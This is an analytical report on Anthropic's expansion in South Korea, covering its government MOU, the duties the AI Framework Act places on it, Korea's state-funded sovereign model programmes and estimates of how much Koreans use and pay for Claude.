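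A shortage of staff may be one reason for the silence. ZDNet Korea reported in a headline on 28 September that six people in Korea work on safety evaluation. The institute's 42 models in 16 months average about one every eleven or twelve days, which leaves a team of that size little time for each. Anthropic's own testers could help, provided they share their methods and leave the judgement to the institute.

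### Claude for up to 60 university researchers

Anthropic has offered free access to researchers linked to the National AI Research Lab, a consortium that includes the universities KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei and POSTECH. They are to use it for work on AI safety, including how to evaluate models, make them robust against errors and attacks, and align them, meaning make them pursue the goals their developers intend. The arrangement also covers broader research on advanced AI.

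The offer costs Anthropic little, since 60 accounts at Encar's price of $100 a month would come to $72,000 a year. Researchers get a tool they might otherwise have to pay for, while Anthropic makes contacts at universities where it may later recruit. The offer's value to safety research depends on the kind of access. With an ordinary account, a researcher can study how Claude answers but cannot examine the model's internal workings or its training data, and Anthropic has not said that the 60 researchers will get more access.

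### Similar agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was the last of four large AI companies to join the government's network. The chipmaker Nvidia is the partner for infrastructure, and the government has signed these agreements with the developers of leading models:

| Company | Date | Korean partner | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Science ministry | AI industry, AI in the public sector, training of specialists |
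| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Science ministry | Safety framework and testing methods, among other subjects |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | AI Safety Institute | Safety tests for high-risk fields, Korean-language tests, international standards |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Science ministry | Korean-language tests, red-team tests of agents, cyber threats, AI in the public sector |

OpenAI's second agreement came a day or two before Anthropic's and overlaps with it. The AI Safety Institute signed it directly and will contribute Korean test data. The two partners will use the data to check for unsafe answers and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They also plan an evaluation framework that accounts for Korean society as well as the language. Korea was the fourth country to make a safety agreement with OpenAI, according to Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country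 To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI was also ahead in the public sector. After its first agreement, the government set up a task force to turn it into projects, and there are no reports of a similar group for Anthropic. Anthropic's MOU stands out mainly for its cybersecurity clauses, which reflect the ministry's worries about Mythos.

The government is better off with several partners than with one. The institute can compare how different companies test their models, and no single company can present its own methods as the only possible ones. Anthropic also cannot claim a special relationship with the Korean state.

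### The AI Framework Act

The Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Framework Act or AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Much of the government's approach is based on this law. Article 6 provides for national AI plans, Article 7 for the president's strategy committee and Article 12 for the AI Safety Institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

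Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides companies' duties into three tracks: transparency, safety for the most advanced models, and wider governance. Under the transparency rules in Article 31, a company must tell users in advance that a product is based on generative AI and label the text, images or other content it produces. Stricter labelling rules apply to artificial sound, images and video that people could mistake for real ones.

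The safety duties in Article 32 apply to models trained with an exceptional amount of computing. The government's Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the act, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just above the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs less than a tenth of the threshold.

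A model falls under these rules only if it meets the computing power threshold, uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk of serious effects on users' safety or basic rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The model's developer has to identify and reduce risks throughout its life, monitor it for accidents and report the results to the ministry.

Further duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the act defines by its use. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the definition includes AI used to assess school pupils or to make certain decisions about public services. Companies that provide AI for these purposes need human supervision, a risk management plan and a way to explain results to the people affected.

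The maximum fine is 30 million won, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which is no more than Anthropic could have to pay for each violation over the October data leak. A company risks a fine for failing to tell users about generative AI, failing to name a required domestic agent, or ignoring a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. Poor safety work on a very large model therefore leads to a fine only if the company also disobeys such an order. The act also has a one-year grace period, as Chung (2026) notes in *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*, so companies have until 22 January 2027 to adjust.

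### Which duties reach Anthropic

The act would apply to Anthropic even without an office in Seoul. It covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. When someone in Busan opens the Claude chat service, Anthropic has to make clear that the answers come from generative AI. If a lawyer uses Law&Company's assistant, Law&Company has to inform the lawyer because it provides the service, even though Claude writes the text. A company whose staff only use Claude for their own work is a user and does not have this duty.

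The safety rules for very large models probably apply to Anthropic's strongest ones. Outsiders cannot calculate the computation used in training exactly without the number of parameters and tokens, but a company competing at the top of the field has likely passed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic would then have to report its risk assessments to the ministry whether or not it had signed an MOU.

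The duties for high-impact AI depend on how customers use Claude. Summarising a ministry's meeting notes would not trigger them, but if an agency used Claude to decide who qualifies for a public service, the supplier of that system would have to arrange human supervision and be able to explain the decisions. The MOU's public-sector clause could therefore lead Anthropic and its partners into the most strictly regulated uses.

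A place of business in Korea matters mainly because of Article 36, which covers domestic agents. A foreign AI company without an address or business location in the country must appoint an agent there if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in the previous year, AI service sales of 10 billion won, or an average of a million users a day in Korea. The agent deals with the ministry for the company, for example by submitting the safety reports, and the company is responsible if the agent breaks the rules. Anthropic almost certainly passed the first threshold, since its run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025.

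Once Anthropic has its own place of business in Korea, it should no longer need an agent. The ministry can contact Choi, and officials investigating a possible violation can visit the office. Anthropic's transparency and safety duties stay the same. It may have met this condition before the office opened in June 2026, since it registered its subsidiary in July 2025, six months before the act took effect. But a Korean sales subsidiary may not count as a place of business of the US parent, which develops the models.

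The Washington think tank ITIF opposes the thresholds in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It argues that revenue and user numbers are weak indicators of risk, and that the act should require closer supervision of foreign and Korean companies only when their systems are high-impact. This is a fair criticism of the thresholds as a measure of danger, but Article 36 has the more modest purpose of letting the ministry reach a foreign company through an agent, much as it can already reach a Korean one at its headquarters.

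### A "shared philosophy" and an MOU that binds nobody

Nam reported that Ciauri based his talk of a "shared philosophy" on Anthropic's belief that AI safety is its ultimate responsibility. But agreeing on principles requires little of a company, and neither side can normally enforce an MOU. Anthropic's agreement with Australia, signed in April 2026, is "not intended to have legal effect", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). It also gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing and commits neither party to future arrangements. The Korean MOU may be worded differently, but neither side has described any part of it as binding.

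Anthropic's slow reporting of the October data leak supports the sceptics. The leak came less than four months after the company agreed to exchange information on cyber threats. The delay did not break the MOU, because the duty to report comes from data protection law and involves a different authority. But Korean officials can hardly rely on shared values to get information quickly.

Anthropic has to follow the AI Framework Act with or without the MOU. The MOU is for help that a ministry could not easily order, such as explanations from Anthropic's engineers of how they attack their own agents, or warnings about new hacking methods. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to cooperate, since a good record with the institute would help it sell to banks and public agencies.

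This defence is convincing about the MOU's purpose, but the law behind it is weak. A fine of $20,000 will not influence a company of Anthropic's size, and the institute lets companies block the publication of test results. The government probably has more power as a customer. It could refuse to buy Claude for public services until Anthropic agrees to publish the Korean safety tests, but neither side has mentioned such a condition.

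## The case for relying on Korean models instead

The ministry that signed an MOU with Anthropic in June 2026 is also paying Korean companies to build models that could one day replace Claude. The policy is called sovereign AI, meaning that a country should have AI models it can build, run and control itself. Some supporters want more than control, including Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, who argues that a sovereign model also has to suit Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Kang Min-seok, a director at Naver's cloud subsidiary, Naver Cloud, wants the country to control its data, computing power and cloud services too.

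Supporters of sovereign AI argue that Korea should build and use its own models. They reason that AI is becoming basic infrastructure, that a foreign government can order its companies to stop supplying Korea, and that Korea would then have no substitute if it lacked its own models.

Science minister Bae made a point close to the claim about infrastructure, though he was writing about national strength. On 29 September 2026 he wrote on Facebook that the gap between countries with frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and those without it "could become far wider than it is today", according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The civil service offers more direct evidence. 남 (2026), in *페이블5가 촉발한 외산 AI 리스크…네이버클라우드, 정부 전용 리전으로 AI 주권 확보*, reported in June that about 40 ministries and public bodies were developing AI services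 on a shared government platform. They were building tools to search laws, analyse documents and answer public enquiries. Many of these tools were still in a test environment, so the Korean state does not yet depend on AI as it depends on electricity, but it is moving in that direction.

After the US order of June 2026, Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, wrote that such incidents "can happen at any time" and that Korea should secure its own capabilities while continuing to cooperate with other countries (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, believes that Washington now treats advanced AI as a military-grade asset and will share it only with countries it trusts.

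Kang applies the argument about substitutes only to part of the economy. He told a public-sector audience that defence and public services need stable supplies for many years and should depend as little as possible on foreign models. Naver Cloud would profit from this, since it is planning a government-only data centre zone in Sejong, physically separate from the internet. Even so, the argument is strongest in these fields, because an army cannot wait while its suppliers rebuild its software, whereas an online shop that loses Claude can manage with a worse tool for a few weeks.

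Vice Minister Ryu goes further than Kang. He told reporters on 2 October that having its own foundation model was the way for Korea to survive (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

### The state programme and its selection rounds

The government launched its foundation model programme in June 2025 as a competition whose winners were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage, and planned to narrow them to two over several rounds.

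The science ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and later admitted the startup Motif Technologies to fill a vacant place. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dropped Motif too on 18 August. The decision was controversial because Motif had the best result on the international benchmark the ministry had chosen.

The benchmark was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in areas such as office work, banking, programming and scientific reasoning. 유 reported that Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. LG had come first in the January round's benchmark tests, so the order depended heavily on which tests the ministry used.

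The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the August round. A Korean public agency's benchmark counted for 15, expert assessments for 35 and user assessments for 25. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on the two benchmarks combined, 2.4 points apart in the expert assessments and 5 points apart in the user assessments. So Motif's large lead on the index was worth at most 4 points, which low marks from experts and users could easily cancel out.

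Ryu said that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application. The ministry did not publish each team's scores, so outsiders cannot check this explanation. In *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Lee (2026) reports that Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The objection evidently failed, because in October only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still competing.

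The state supports the teams mainly with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI models. In the second half of 2026 each team is getting about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half. Renting 1,000 of them for six months would cost around 40 billion won (just under $30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

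The ministry intends to choose the last two teams in February 2027. 유 reported that it would then keep supporting them as originally planned, but Ryu said at the same briefing that the ministry was still considering whether to support the two in the same way or adapt the support to its new policy.

### How the Korean models compare with Claude

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Claude was very probably among the nine American or Chinese models ahead of it. Ryu said the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round.

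On these scores, the teams still in the competition are also well short of the 95% target. Motif scored 47, so the best model in the world must have scored at least that much. Upstage, the best of the three remaining teams, scored 37, which is at most 79% of the top score and probably much less.

In the Seoul National University test of October 2026, Korean and foreign models answered the same questions, which allows a more direct comparison. The press report on it called the result a win on points for GPT and Claude, although Korean developers might have expected their models to do best in Korean. But the test did not cover programming, which is what Naver's engineers use Claude for.

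The government also has doubts about the programme. In August, Bae said its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials have acknowledged that the 95% target became harder to reach as foreign models improved, and that Anthropic's Mythos in particular changed their view of the competition.

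### A second programme for frontier models

The ministry is therefore planning a separate frontier AI programme with 4.7 trillion won of state money, due to start in March 2027. It has set aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the state's investment with private money.

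Ryu said that a team with 1,000 GPUs could not catch up with the frontier, and that the experts and companies the ministry had consulted wanted it to concentrate its resources. The ministry had considered giving the extra computing power to the winners of the existing programme, but 유 reported that it set up a separate one because it feared favouring particular companies. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry planned to invite applications in December 2026, as soon as parliament had passed the budget, and to choose the recipients around February.

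Even with this money, Ryu thinks it is unrealistic to compete on equal terms with heavily funded American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. His goal is a model close to the best Chinese open models, which anyone can download. He said such a model could solve a great many problems but would not replace the strongest version of Claude.

Critics ask why the government needs two programmes. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the first one began, and said that "what was lacking was our strategy". Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the first programme was itself supposed to produce a frontier model. He wants the ministry to say what it hopes to achieve and by when, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. Bae replies that the existing programme is meant to spread AI through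 industry and the public sector, and the new one to deal with cyber threats and problems that earlier AI could not solve.

### Naver builds its own models and uses Claude Code

Naver complicates both sides' arguments. It has developed its own family of large models, HyperCLOVA X, and its cloud subsidiary warns the government against relying on foreign AI. Yet Naver's engineers use Claude Code. 이 reported that technical executives from Anthropic visited Naver to meet its developers on the eve of the Seoul office's opening.

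Naver kept developing its own models after it left the state programme. In June 2026 it launched an AI search service that runs on a version of HyperCLOVA X adapted for fast, low-cost answers. The service has passed 10 million users. That month Naver Cloud also released a small model for drones and tactical vehicles, which have little computing power on board, according to 유. In September the science ministry chose Naver Cloud to lead development of a cybersecurity model. The company is building separate versions for attack and defence, based on HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE, 유 reported.

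Naver Cloud is also working on a larger HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters. *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reports that the company wants to compete with Chinese models on how much a model achieves with each token it processes.

Naver, Korea's best-known model developer, seems to choose models according to the risk. It uses its own in its search service, which it could not easily replace, and offers Korean models to the army and the ministries. But critics of sovereign AI can point out that it buys an American tool, Claude Code, to make its programmers more productive. If the programmers lost Claude Code, they would work more slowly for a while, but Naver would still have all the code they had written with it. This practice supports Kang's argument about defence and public services but weakens the broader claim that Korean companies should generally use Korean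 models.

Two of the three teams remaining in the state programme come from groups that pay Anthropic. LG AI Research is competing while its sister company LG CNS introduces Claude. SK Telecom is competing in the programme and is also a Claude customer.

### Can Korean developers raise enough money?

The week Anthropic went public in November 2026, the news site ZDNet Korea covered the worry that investors' money would flow to a few US laboratories. *앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'* (장, 2026) used Upstage as its main example. Upstage had raised about 180 billion won in April and was reportedly seeking another 200 billion won in September, ahead of its own planned listing. Anthropic's listing raised about 600 times the amount Upstage was seeking in September. Korean venture capital funds are small by international standards and can invest only limited sums in any one company, while the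 cost of developing models is rising quickly.

Other governments have bought shares in their national AI developers. In October Canada promised to invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere. That is about 1.5 trillion won by 장's conversion, while Upstage is worth only about 2 trillion won. In September France's public investment bank joined a €3 billion funding round for Mistral. Samsung Electronics led that round, so some Korean capital for AI goes to foreign competitors of Korean developers.

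The worry is mostly about the future. Upstage has raised money this year, and its estimated value has gone up. 장 relies partly on unnamed people in the industry and does not report that any investor turned Upstage down because of Anthropic. Ansel Tan of the data company PitchBook thinks the listing could increase investors' confidence in AI companies generally but also draw capital away from smaller Asian laboratories.

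The frontier programme could ease the shortage, because the state plans to provide the 4.7 trillion won as equity, much as Canada is doing with Cohere. Ryu has promised startups a fair chance to take part, but they will find it much harder than LG or SK to raise the matching private money. The programme may therefore give the least help to the companies most short of capital. Upstage formed a partnership with Cohere on 17 November, which 장 sees partly as a way to meet international investors.

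### Would a Korean model be good enough?

Supporters of sovereign AI also have to assume that a Korean model could do the foreign model's work. Lim doubts this, although he agrees that Washington can cut Korea off. He expects replacing the leading models through the state programme to be extremely difficult, and thinks the programme is mainly useful for developing Korea's AI industry and skills. He would rather Korea use its strength in chips to keep its access to foreign models.

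He disputes the conclusion without challenging any of the three premises. A country may have no substitute for Claude and still be unable to build one. The benchmark results support him for now, as does Ryu's decision to aim for the level of the Chinese models.

Bae responds that industry does not always need a massive frontier model and should choose AI based on cost, speed, security and specialisation. This is convincing for a drone, which needs a model small enough to run on board, or for a factory that repeats the same task thousands of times a day. It is less convincing for finding software flaws, because an attacker with a better model may find one the defender missed.

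A related objection is that Korean companies would fall behind foreign competitors if they had to use weaker tools. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University comes closest to making it. He predicts that companies and public bodies will prefer a Korean frontier model to the existing programme's models as soon as they can get one, and he questions whether that programme should continue. Companies have the same reason to prefer Claude today.

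This objection applies to making companies use Korean models. The state could still fund such models as a reserve, but developers learn what to improve from paying customers. If Korean companies bought Claude for all their demanding work, the reserve models might not be good enough when the companies needed them.

### Several suppliers, or models to download

Companies can also protect themselves by using several foreign models, as Samsung SDS does. LG CNS, which already had a partnership with OpenAI for the business version of ChatGPT, signed a contract for Claude in June 2026, according to 한 (2026) in *LG CNS, 챗GPT 이어 클로드도 품는다…기업 AX 확대 가속*. The government also allows participants in its "AI for everyone" scheme to use foreign models, which led to a debate about whether the scheme fits its sovereign AI policy, 유 reported.

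Having contracts with several AI providers challenges the claim that a country without its own models has no substitute. If only Claude becomes unavailable, LG CNS can give its employees ChatGPT the same day. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so contracts with all three would be little help if the US government restricted access to advanced models in general.

Models with downloadable weights give better protection against such a ban. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A Korean ministry could keep a copy in Sejong, and neither the developer nor a foreign government could switch it off from abroad. Naver Cloud itself plans a platform that combines foreign models of this kind with Korean ones, and is working with chipmaker Nvidia on its Nemotron models.

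Downloadable models therefore also count against the claim that Korea needs its own models to have a substitute, though they do not remove every form of dependence. If a foreign developer stopped releasing new versions, whether by choice or on its government's orders, the copy in Sejong would gradually become outdated. Korea would also still need the chips and engineers to run it.

Chinese models are a particular problem for the state's frontier programme because Korean companies can already download them. Ryu wants to spend 4.7 trillion won on a model close to the best of these. The Korean model would have to offer something they lack, such as training data that Korean authorities can inspect, a better fit with the country's language and industry, or future versions that no foreign government can withhold. These benefits matter more to the army and the ministries than to most companies,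 so the state may have to be the main customer.

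## How much Koreans use Claude

Anthropic justified its Seoul office largely by how much Koreans already use Claude. The company's figures compare Korea with other countries, so they don't show how many Koreans use Claude or how its use there compares with ChatGPT's. Korean market trackers estimate both. They estimate that Claude's app had only about 140,000 monthly users in Korea in the month Anthropic announced the office, and that this number has grown very quickly since.

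### How Anthropic counts use by country

The national rankings come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the September 2025 edition, the company analysed 1 million conversations held that August on Claude.ai, its chat service, and requests that business customers' software sent to Claude, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025). The January 2026 edition used another million conversations and a million software requests, all from 13 to 20 November 2025, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* reports. Anthropic anonymises the transcripts and has Claude answer set questions about them, such as whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use.

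Anthropic also sorts the Claude.ai conversations by country. It most likely uses the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and usually shows the connection's location. If so, a Korean who connects through a server in Japan counts as a user in Japan.

Large countries have more conversations simply because they have more people, so Anthropic adjusts for population with its usage index. Anthropic (2026) defines the index for each country as:

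usage index = share of all Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country with an index of 1 uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Denmark, with an index of 2.1, uses it about twice as much as expected. The index counts conversations, so an engineer who starts twenty a day adds as much to Korea's share as twenty people who start one each.

Anthropic's statement that Koreans use Claude at several times the "expected" rate is based on population alone. Income explains part of the difference. Anthropic found in September 2025 that a country with 1% higher economic output per person tended to have a 0.7% higher usage index. Koreans also use AI in general more than people in most countries do. In the second quarter of 2026, 40.6% of them used generative AI, the twelfth-highest rate in the world, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI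 adoption*. An index well above 1 is therefore weak evidence that Koreans prefer Claude to other AI services.

### From the index to Korea's share of all use

To convert an index of 3.5 into a share of all Claude use, we need Korea's share of the working-age population, which we can estimate using India's figures. In August 2025, India accounted for 7.2% of Claude.ai use, according to *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026), and Anthropic put India's index at 0.27. This implies that India had about 27% of the working-age population (7.2% ÷ 0.27).

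The 27% figure for India is well above its real share of the world's working-age people, which is just under a fifth, probably because Anthropic leaves out countries where it does not offer Claude, above all China. Korea has roughly 36 million people aged 15 to 64 and India roughly 980 million, so Korea's share on the same basis is 27% × 36 ÷ 980, or about 1%. Multiplying that by 3.5 gives Korea about 3.5% of all Claude use.

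South Korea's published share of Claude use in August 2025 was 3.7%, level with Brazil and Japan, so the estimate is plausible. The United States had 21.6%. Roughly one Claude conversation in 28 comes from South Korea, which is a lot for a country of its size but a small part of Anthropic's business.

### Why Korea's rank fell

Anthropic's claims about Korea use different samples and sometimes different measures. In October 2025 Anthropic placed Korea in the top five for both total use and use per person, based on the August sample. Korea was fifth on both lists. In the November sample it was still in the top five for total use, but its index of use per person was 3.12, according to Rozumny's *Claude AI Usage by Country*. That put it seventh among the leading countries Rozumny lists, behind Israel, Singapore, the United States, Australia, Switzerland and Canada.

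Anthropic's claims of May and June 2026 are based on the edition published in March, for which Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. In May Anthropic said Korea's usage rate was more than 3.5 times what its population would predict. In June it called Korea one of the "top dozen" countries for Claude.ai use. It didn't specify total use or use per person, but it almost certainly meant the latter, because a share of about 3.5% should keep Korea near fifth place in total use. *South Koreans use artificial intelligence far more than average*, a short article on a trivia site, also ranks Korea twelfth of 116 countries in use per person.

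The newest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index dates from late June 2026, and in mid-November the index's web page still listed 26 June as its last update. Korea's usage rate in this edition was 3.78 times the expected rate, according to 이데일리's *앤스로픽 "한국, 기대치 3.78배 뛰어넘는 AI 핵심 시장* (2026). The text of the June report does not rank Korea.

| Conversations from | Rank in total use | Rank in use per person | Usage index |
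|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 5th | 5th | about 3.8 (calculated from the 3.7% share) |
| 13–20 November 2025 | top five | 7th | 3.12 |
| 5–12 February 2026 | no figure | 12th | more than 3.5 |
| Spring 2026 | no figure | no figure | 3.78 |

Korea's rank in Claude use per person fell in both later samples. Between August and November its index fell, so its share of all Claude use shrank. Between November and February its index rose, but Korea still dropped five places because other countries gained more. By the spring Korea's index was back to about its August 2025 level.

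A country's use of Claude can grow even as its share shrinks, because total use is growing. Worldwide use rose about twentyfold in a year, according to 이데일리's *클로드 20배 성장했지만…챗GPT, AI 챗봇 이용량 81% 독주* (2026). If Korea's share had fallen from 3.7% to 3% over that year, Koreans would still have used Claude about 16 times as much as before.

Small changes in the index are weak evidence of changes in use. Before the June edition, each sample covered about a week, and exams or a public holiday can make a week unusual. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day and combined ordinary chats with those in Claude Cowork, so that edition's value of 3.78 is not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

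### The sixfold growth in Claude Code users

Anthropic also said in October 2025 that weekly Claude Code users in Korea had grown sixfold in four months. This statistic counts people who used the tool at least once in a week, not how much they used it. It also doesn't show how many users there were, since sixfold growth could mean a rise from 500 to 3,000 or from 50,000 to 300,000.

A sixfold rise in users in four months is growth of about 57% a month. That pace cannot last, because it would multiply the number of users by 216 in a year. Anthropic called Korea's growth "particularly strong" but published no comparable figure for other countries. The tool was new everywhere, so its user numbers may have grown almost as fast elsewhere.

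The claim adds information to the rankings, which covered only conversations on Claude.ai and left out Claude Code. A country with many programmers could have a modest usage index and still be one of Anthropic's best markets.

### What Koreans use Claude for

The June 2026 edition also broke down Korean use by purpose. *韓, 투자 판단·PPT 작성에 AI 적극 활용…글로벌 평균 이상* (김, 2026) reports that the largest category, at 4.8% of use, was writing about oneself, such as the personal statements that Korean employers ask applicants for. It was followed by coursework (4.7%), purchase and investment decisions (4.4%), running a business (4.0%) and preparing presentations (3.5%).

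Koreans' use of Claude differs most from the world average in questions about purchases and investments, which make up 2.2 times the average share. Presentations and research each make up 1.7 times the average share, and editing documents 1.5 times.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement a month earlier that Korean use leaned heavily towards "technical and creative work", because none of the five largest categories is technical. But together those categories account for only about a fifth of Korean use, and programming may be spread over many smaller ones. In September 2025 software development was the most common use in every country Anthropic tracked. Some programmers have probably moved from the chat service to Claude Code since then, which would raise the share of essays and slides in the chat figures.

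### What the index leaves out

Anthropic's samples include requests that customers' software sends directly to the company, but Anthropic breaks down only Claude.ai use by country. Korea's index therefore doesn't count the use of Claude in Korean firms' own programs. It also doesn't count use through cloud providers, such as Hanwha Solutions' use of Claude through Amazon.

Use inside other companies' products is missing too. Shoppers whose questions Channel Talk answers with Claude and lawyers who use Law&Company's assistant may not know that Claude is involved. The thousands of Naver engineers who have Claude Code could use it all day without affecting the rankings that Anthropic cited when it opened the office.

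The index therefore understates how much Korean companies use Claude, possibly by a lot. But it does so for every country, and American companies also reach Claude through Amazon and build it into their products. If the index included all these uses, Korea could rank higher or lower than twelfth.

### App users compared with ChatGPT and Gemini

Two Korean market trackers, WiseApp and Mobile Index, estimate how many people open each AI app at least once a month. ZDNet Korea reported WiseApp's results for September 2026, and *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reported Mobile Index's results for October.

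| App | WiseApp, September 2026 | Mobile Index, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.7 million | 18.8 million |
| Gemini | 9.9 million | no figure |
| Claude | 4.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Perplexity | 1.3 million | 0.6 million |
| A.dot (SK Telecom) | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| WRTN | 0.4 million | no figure |

WiseApp's and Mobile Index's estimates of how many people use Claude differ by a factor of almost two. *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는* (주, 2026), another report from late September, gave a lower figure still, nearly 1.5 million monthly users. WiseApp extrapolates from a panel of smartphone users and warns that its estimates may differ from actual use. But both trackers put ChatGPT far ahead, with about six times as many users as Claude according to WiseApp and nine times as many according to Mobile Index.

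They also disagree about second place, which WiseApp gives to Gemini and Mobile Index gives to Claude. Mobile Index cautions that its Gemini figure may not reflect actual use, because Koreans can also use Gemini inside Google's main app. Gemini probably has more users than Claude.

Claude's growth in Korea is more certain than its number of users. Mobile Index estimates that its monthly users rose about 15-fold in the year to October 2026, from 140,000 at the time of Anthropic's announcement. The time they spent in the app rose 22-fold, to 3.88 million hours a month. This is close to the twentyfold growth in Claude use worldwide and is consistent with an index that was about the same in spring 2026 as in August 2025. ChatGPT's Korean users grew by 44% over the same year, but from a much larger base of 13 million.

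A country could thus have ranked in the top five in October 2025 with very few users, because Claude's app was little used in most countries. The 140,000 figure excludes people who opened Claude in a web browser, but ChatGPT's 13 million also excludes browser users.

The Korean apps are small, and one of them, A.dot, lost 42.5% of its monthly users in a year, according to Mobile Index. WRTN's developer is a Claude customer, so some of the app's 380,000 users may be using Claude without opening Anthropic's app. WiseApp's rankings understate Naver's AI audience because they count only general-purpose chat services with their own app. That excludes Naver's AI search service, which has more than 10 million users.

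Three out of four Koreans who used Claude's app in October 2026 also used ChatGPT, according to 이 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 韓 AI 유료 시장서 두각…카드 결제액 오픈AI 1.5배*. The share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose from 0.9% to 8.2% in a year. Claude seems to be mainly a second tool, often for work. On an average weekday, 482,000 people opened its app, and 18% fewer did so at weekends, twice the drop for ChatGPT.

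### Card payments

Mobile Index estimates that Koreans paid Anthropic 108.6 billion won (about $73 million) by credit and debit card in October 2026, more than the 70.9 billion won they paid OpenAI. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in March, with 49.5 billion won.

OpenAI had more paying customers than Anthropic, 788,000 to 684,000, and about nine times as many app users. Anthropic's paying customers spent an average of 159,000 won a month, compared with 90,000 won for OpenAI's, which fits Anthropic's focus on programmers and businesses. The tracker includes company cards, and one card can pay for a whole team, so the averages don't show what a typical individual pays.

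The ranking is different when only spending inside the phone apps is counted. 정 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격* that the market research firm Sensor Tower ranked Claude second to ChatGPT by revenue among AI apps on Korean iPhones between 1 January and 5 June 2026. Claude had passed Gemini on 23 March. On its best day, 5 May, the app took in about $104,000, more than twice as much as the day before. Downloads had hardly changed, so Sensor Tower suspected that existing users had started paying or moved to more expensive plans.

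Even a month of such days would bring in only $3.2 million, less than a tenth of Mobile Index's estimate of card payments in March. Koreans evidently spend most of the money outside the iPhone app, for example by subscribing on a computer. Phone app rankings therefore leave out much of the paid use in Korea.

Sensor Tower's figures independently support Anthropic's claim that Korea is one of its leading markets. Korea accounted for 4.7% of the Claude app's worldwide revenue, second to the United States at 41.1%. It ranked third in revenue for the ChatGPT app, after the United States and Japan. Korea ranks higher by Claude app revenue than in any of Anthropic's own lists, probably because Korean users are more willing or able to pay than users in India, where people have more conversations with Claude.

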